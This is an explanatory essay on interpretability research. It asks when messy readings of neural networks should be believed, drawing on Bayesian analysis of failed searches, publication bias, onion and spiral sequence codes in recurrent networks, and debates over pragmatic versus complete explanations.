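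The test on untrained networks is the one most often missing. It matters less for modular addition, where an untrained network's embeddings are random and would not be expected to form circles. It would be more informative for character counts and truth, because even random layers can pass on useful information about nearby words. In one of Voita and Titov's experiments, probes for parts of speech were right 91.3 per cent of the time on ELMo's word embeddings alone, 95.7 per cent when a layer with random weights was added, and 97.8 per cent when the trained layer was used instead. By accuracy, the random layer gave about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings. The online code separated the two layers more clearly, at 294,000 bits for the random layer and 192,000 for the trained one.

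## When a messy reading should be believed

Researchers found or proposed a cleaner account in all seven cases, but nobody has done so for some other untidy results. The more likely a search was to find a cleaner account if one existed, the more its failure suggests that the network really is messy.

### What a failed search shows

Let q be the probability, before anyone searches, that a clean account exists, and let d be the probability that the search finds it if it does. A search can fail because it misses an existing account, which has probability q(1 − d), or because there is no account to find, which has probability 1 − q. These add up to 1 − qd. After a failed search, the probability that a clean account exists is therefore

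q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

Suppose q is 0.5. If the search had only a 30 per cent chance of finding the account, the result is 0.35/0.85 = 0.41, so the failure has changed little. If it had a 90 per cent chance, the result is 0.05/0.55 = 0.09. Other starting points give these values:

| Probability before the search (q) | After failure, d = 0.3 | After failure, d = 0.6 | After failure, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
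| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Someone who starts out confident that networks are tidy can therefore still think a clean account is about as likely as not to exist, even after a strong search fails to find one.

Repeating a search helps only if the new attempt can find what the old one would miss. If two independent searches each have a 30 per cent chance of finding the cleaner account, the chance that at least one finds it is 51 per cent, but if both would miss it in the same cases, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Linear probes for black and white failed at every layer of the Othello network, but they all used the same labels, so the extra layers added almost no evidence against a linear code in other labels.

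Researchers can estimate d by hiding a known structure in artificial data and checking whether their method finds it. In the test by Korznikov and colleagues, two common dictionary designs missed nearly all the known directions, so if those designs found nothing in a real network, that would be very weak evidence that nothing was there.

The formula also assumes that the search never reports a clean account where none exists. If it does so with probability e, the result becomes

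q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − e)].

When e equals d, this equals q, so the failure provides no evidence. Alignment maps flexible enough to match an algorithm to an untrained network have this problem.

### Why famous reversals give no base rate

We can't use the seven cases to estimate q by counting how many messy readings later gave way to clean ones, because these cases are well known partly for being striking.

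Failed searches for order are also harder to publish. Suppose researchers look for a clean account of 100 networks with messy readings. Twenty of the networks have one, and the researchers find it in ten. If they publish all ten successes but only nine of the 90 failures, ten of the 19 published searches, or 53 per cent, will have succeeded, although only 20 per cent of the networks have a clean account.

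Researchers also tend to stop searching once they have an account they like. When a result is untidy, they try new labels or a different layer, so wrong accounts that look tidy get fewer tests. The Clock account, for example, stood from 2023 until 2025, when a team reported that the released Clock network did not have the shape that account requires.

The literature on linear representations shows how strong the preference for tidy accounts can be. In their survey, Lee and colleagues list 11 papers that report examples of linear features, six that report counterexamples, and nearly 40 that assume linearity to justify a method. Their summary of the experimental evidence has 18 entries, and in only one of them the researchers looked for a representation and found none. We would expect this if failures went unpublished, but it doesn't prove that they do, since a survey of representations naturally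 collects the ones people found.

Estimating how often messy readings are overturned would require a list of them compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. The known reversals are more useful as a guide to where to look for a cleaner reading. A search that tries relative labels, groups of neurons and curves is more likely to find one than a search that tries a single linear probe.

### Recurrent networks that store order as size

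It also helps to have a case in which a failed search for linear codes seems to have been right. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small networks to repeat a sequence of up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30. They used gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU reads one symbol at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single list of numbers, called its state. It updates the state with

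h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ u_t,

where u_t is the new content, z_t is a list of gates between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. After the last symbol, the state must contain the whole sequence in order. States had between 48 and 1,024 numbers, and even the smallest networks repeated 95 per cent of sequences perfectly.

The researchers first expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of directions. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then replaced the values in the dimensions for one or more positions with values from another sequence, and checked whether the network repeated the intended mixture exactly. When this failed on the smaller networks, they tried the same method with pairs of neighbouring symbols.

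In the largest networks, different gates closed abruptly at different positions, but in small networks all the gates closed gradually together, so each new symbol entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. The researchers therefore proposed a third idea, the onion representation, in which a symbol's direction shows which symbol it is and its size shows its position.

A toy version with one number shows why linear probes can't read such a code. Let A be +1 and B be −1, and store the first symbol at full size and the second at 0.4. The four possible sequences are then:

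| Sequence | Stored number |
|---|---|
| B, B | −1.4 |
| B, A | −0.6 |
| A, B | 0.6 |
| A, A | 1.4 |

The sign of the stored number gives the first symbol. But as that number rises, the second symbol alternates between B and A, so no single threshold can separate the two. A decoder has to read the first symbol, subtract its contribution, and then read the second symbol from the sign of what remains. The GRU can do this because it receives each symbol it outputs as its next input, so it can remove that symbol from the state.

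To test the idea on the real networks, Csordás and colleagues replaced the symbol at position j by adding a scaled difference between two learned symbol vectors:

h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (x_new − x_old), with s_j = gγ^j + βj + b.

The lists g, γ, β and b set how the scale changes with position in each dimension. The table gives the share of edits after which the network repeated the whole intended sequence:

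| Size of the state | Directions for each position | Directions for each pair | Onion edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When the researchers fixed γ and β at 1, which removed the exponential decay, accuracy on the 64-number networks fell to 21 per cent. Neither linear probes nor probes with a hidden layer could decode the sequence from these networks. But a probe built to peel off one symbol at a time was right 98 per cent of the time.

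The linear search's failure is informative here because the same method worked on the larger networks. It also worked on equally small networks that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, so small states alone don't explain the failure. The original Othello study had no comparable check that its linear probes would find a linear record of the board if one existed.

The onion edit's success is weaker evidence by itself, because the edit also worked on large networks that store each position in separate directions. Csordás and colleagues think this happens because the gates close in order in every network, and a combination of different decay rates can imitate sharp closures. The evidence for onion representations therefore depends on both the failure of the linear methods and the success of the onion edits.

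Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks learn the onion code because they lack room for a separate direction for every combination of symbol and position. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, and the network's state has only 64 numbers. The onion code needs 30 directions, one per symbol, each used at nine sizes.

This reading is messy by the definition used so far, because only a nonlinear decoder can recover the sequence. But it is also short. For a state of 64 numbers, the onion edit has 2,176 weights (30 × 64 for the symbols and 4 × 64 for the scales). So a network can store a sequence nonlinearly without being complicated.

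### Later versions of the onion

In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tested the onion on a different recurrent network, trained to repeat English words one speech sound at a time. They measured how much each sound changed the network's state. The changes got smaller later in the word, as the onion predicts. But the direction of the change made by the same sound also differed more as its positions grew further apart, whereas in an onion the direction would stay fixed.

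The study proposed a spiral, in which the scale shrinks and the direction turns by a constant angle at each position. The angle differs between pairs of dimensions. When one sound was edited to turn a real word into an invented one, the spiral edit worked 72 per cent of the time and the onion edit 63 per cent. Swapping separate directions for each position never worked. The spiral has fewer adjustable numbers than the onion, so its advantage doesn't come from extra flexibility. However, the study covers only one trained network, of a different type from the original GRUs, and doesn't show that those GRUs used spirals.

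Momeni and colleagues also reinterpret both codes as a compressed form of an older idea, the tensor product representation, which pairs each filler, such as a symbol, with a role, such as a position, and adds up the tensor products of the pairs. If the filler is (2, 1) and the role is (1, 3), their tensor product is the table of all products of their entries, with rows (2, 6) and (1, 3). The onion edit multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, which gives only the table's diagonal, (2, 3). If no role vector is a linear combination of the others, a weighted sum can recover each filler exactly from the sum of the full tables, but not necessarily from the sum of their diagonals.

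This makes the storage rule look more familiar, since the state is still a plain sum of contributions. The original result isn't wrong, though, because reading the sequence back requires a nonlinear step, and the linear methods still fail there.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, report that full tensor products, followed by a linear transformation, closely approximate the states of many networks. Their strictest test replaces the network's own encoding of an input with this approximation and checks whether the network still gives the right output. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, ran this test on recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of six numbers. The outputs were right 99.97 per cent of the time, even though ordinary linear probes did less well at some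 positions in the gated networks. Those networks had states of 256 numbers, so the result doesn't show what the smallest GRUs do.

### Whether untidiness usually means a wrong frame

After his work on Othello, Nanda thought that apparent mysteries tend to disappear once researchers find the right way to describe a network. The best argument for this is that with relative labels, the linear probe worked, edits no longer needed gradient descent, and the neurons began to make sense. An arbitrary relabelling would be unlikely to do all three. Nanda saw the same pattern in modular addition, which became clearer when he described numbers as waves.

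McCoy and colleagues show that a simple code can easily look like noise. If A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3, the pair CA can be stored as (3, 1). Multiplying this by a table of weights with the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3) gives (7, 0), while AC becomes (5, 8). A person can't see the letters in the new numbers, but the pairs are still arranged systematically, and a later layer can easily undo the change.

Critics can reply that these successes come from tasks with a known solution. Nanda called the extension from Othello to language models speculative, because Othello is far simpler than language and the Othello network probably has more capacity than it needs. Zhang and McCoy used sentences with a fixed pattern, so they knew which words and roles to look for. Even so, their equation was guaranteed to explain only about 60 per cent of the variation in the language models they tested, compared with over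 90 per cent in models designed to summarise sentences. They measured the language models at the full stop, and suggest that the representation there may not fully summarise the sentence.

Nanda has since become less optimistic about complete explanations. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum thread about the interview, quotes him as blaming "all kinds of complexities and messiness". He doubts that researchers can understand a whole model well enough to guarantee its behaviour, but they could still find clean accounts of particular parts.

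### Whether large networks are too complex for short explanations

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that trained networks are complex systems that resist short explanations, and that mechanistic interpretability has failed because it assumes otherwise.

A counting argument supports messy readings. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. A language model also has to store many unrelated facts that no formula generates, such as the names of capitals and chief executives. If the facts are irregular, a full account of the network has to contain them.

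But training doesn't choose weights at random, so the counting argument shows only that short descriptions are rare among all possible networks. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reply that networks are complex but not opaque, because researchers can record every weight and activation and repeat any experiment. They argue that this complexity hides regularities, such as simple laws relating a model's performance to its size and training data.

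That reply is incomplete. The theory Simon and colleagues have in mind mainly concerns averages and the course of training, and they say it should not try to describe everything. A gas obeys simple laws even though nobody could list the paths of its molecules. A network could likewise follow simple laws of training and still contain a circuit with thousands of exceptions.

The Othello and line-break results contradict the stronger claim that the field has provided no insight. Researchers correctly predicted that the characters @@ would disrupt Claude's line breaks. Hendrycks and Hiscott's view is more plausible for a whole language model than for one variable within it, so q should be higher for a narrow question than for a broad one.

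### Whether to judge explanations by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, proposed in 2025 that researchers should worry less about complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends measuring progress on concrete test tasks connected to safety. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probes, and designing more complex ones only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but within a time limit and with a practical task at the end to check the result.

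A test task can expose an explanation that only looks convincing. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cited Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness of evaluations, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complicated methods. A researcher who only wants to change a model's behaviour may not need to know whether the mechanism is tidy.

Usefulness is a poor guide to whether a messy reading is true. Edits based on the nonlinear Othello probe changed colours almost as reliably as edits made with the linear method, so a team judging by colour changes alone would have had little reason to keep looking and would have missed the account that explained the neurons. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* likewise criticises judging interpretability tools by a chosen performance measure.

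A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. This is a fair point about the value of basic research, but it doesn't help identify which projects will prove useful. Time limits also affect how to interpret a failure. A team that stops after two weeks because the work no longer seems worthwhile has made a reasonable decision about its time, but it has learned little about whether the network is messy.

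### Evidence for real messiness

None of these positions settles what a particular network does. To support a messy reading, researchers need evidence that the untidy parts exist and affect what the network does, and they need to have looked for a tidier account without finding one.

A messy reading is more believable, first, when the search method works elsewhere but still finds none of the expected order. This happened in the GRU study and in a study covered by Lee and colleagues' survey, which found linear codes for relations between names that often appear together but not for rarer ones. Because the method worked on the common relations in the same models, its failure on the rare ones is harder to blame on the method. The models may still store the rare relations in a nonlinear code, or not at all.

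Researchers can also test whether the network's performance depends on the untidy parts. They can replace a component's output with what the clean account predicts, measure the loss in performance, and then add back the remainder that the account leaves out. If performance recovers only with the remainder, the clean account is incomplete. For example, the waves that describe GPT-J's addition neurons preserved only about 75 per cent of the neurons' performance. But a necessary remainder isn't always messy. It may contain a second simple mechanism, as in the modular addition network, where the extra waves looked like error until researchers described them.

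Momeni and colleagues found a more specific exception. Their spiral edit succeeded 72 per cent of the time overall, but 87 per cent when they left out invented words containing a run of three sounds that never occurs in the training words. The network could repeat all of these words without an edit, so it wasn't simply unable to produce them. A rule based only on sound and position therefore leaves out something the network learned about English, which experiments with random sequences could not have revealed.

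Agreement between methods is further evidence if the methods rest on different assumptions. The dictionaries that agreed on how to divide up Claude's character counts were all designed to return separate features, so their agreement could not rule out a single curve. Agreement between a dictionary, a direct analysis of the weights and an intervention would be stronger evidence. Hu and colleagues warn that even a single method can give different results if researchers change how they alter the input or score the output, so a messy reading should also hold up under those changes.

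They also recommend checking what stays the same across training runs. If the components vary but the steps of the computation don't, the mess may be specific to one implementation, and a higher-level description may be clean. If the same exceptions return in every run, the network is more likely to have learned them from its task.

Intervening on a component can make it seem less or more important than it is. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers switch off attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. An important component may therefore show only a small effect. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption partly reflects the shock to other regions, so a large effect can exaggerate what a component normally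 does.

An experiment on mice shows how to establish that a system has overlapping mechanisms. Before a planned movement, neurons in both halves of the brain show preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity quickly returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Both results were needed to show that the two halves were partly redundant and that either could restore the other.

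A similar test could be run on the Othello network's late-game shortcuts. Researchers would first have to identify the components that seem to predict legal moves without the full board. They could then disable those components alone, the stored board alone, and both together. If the network still predicted legal moves after losing either one but failed after losing both, that would be direct evidence of two working mechanisms.
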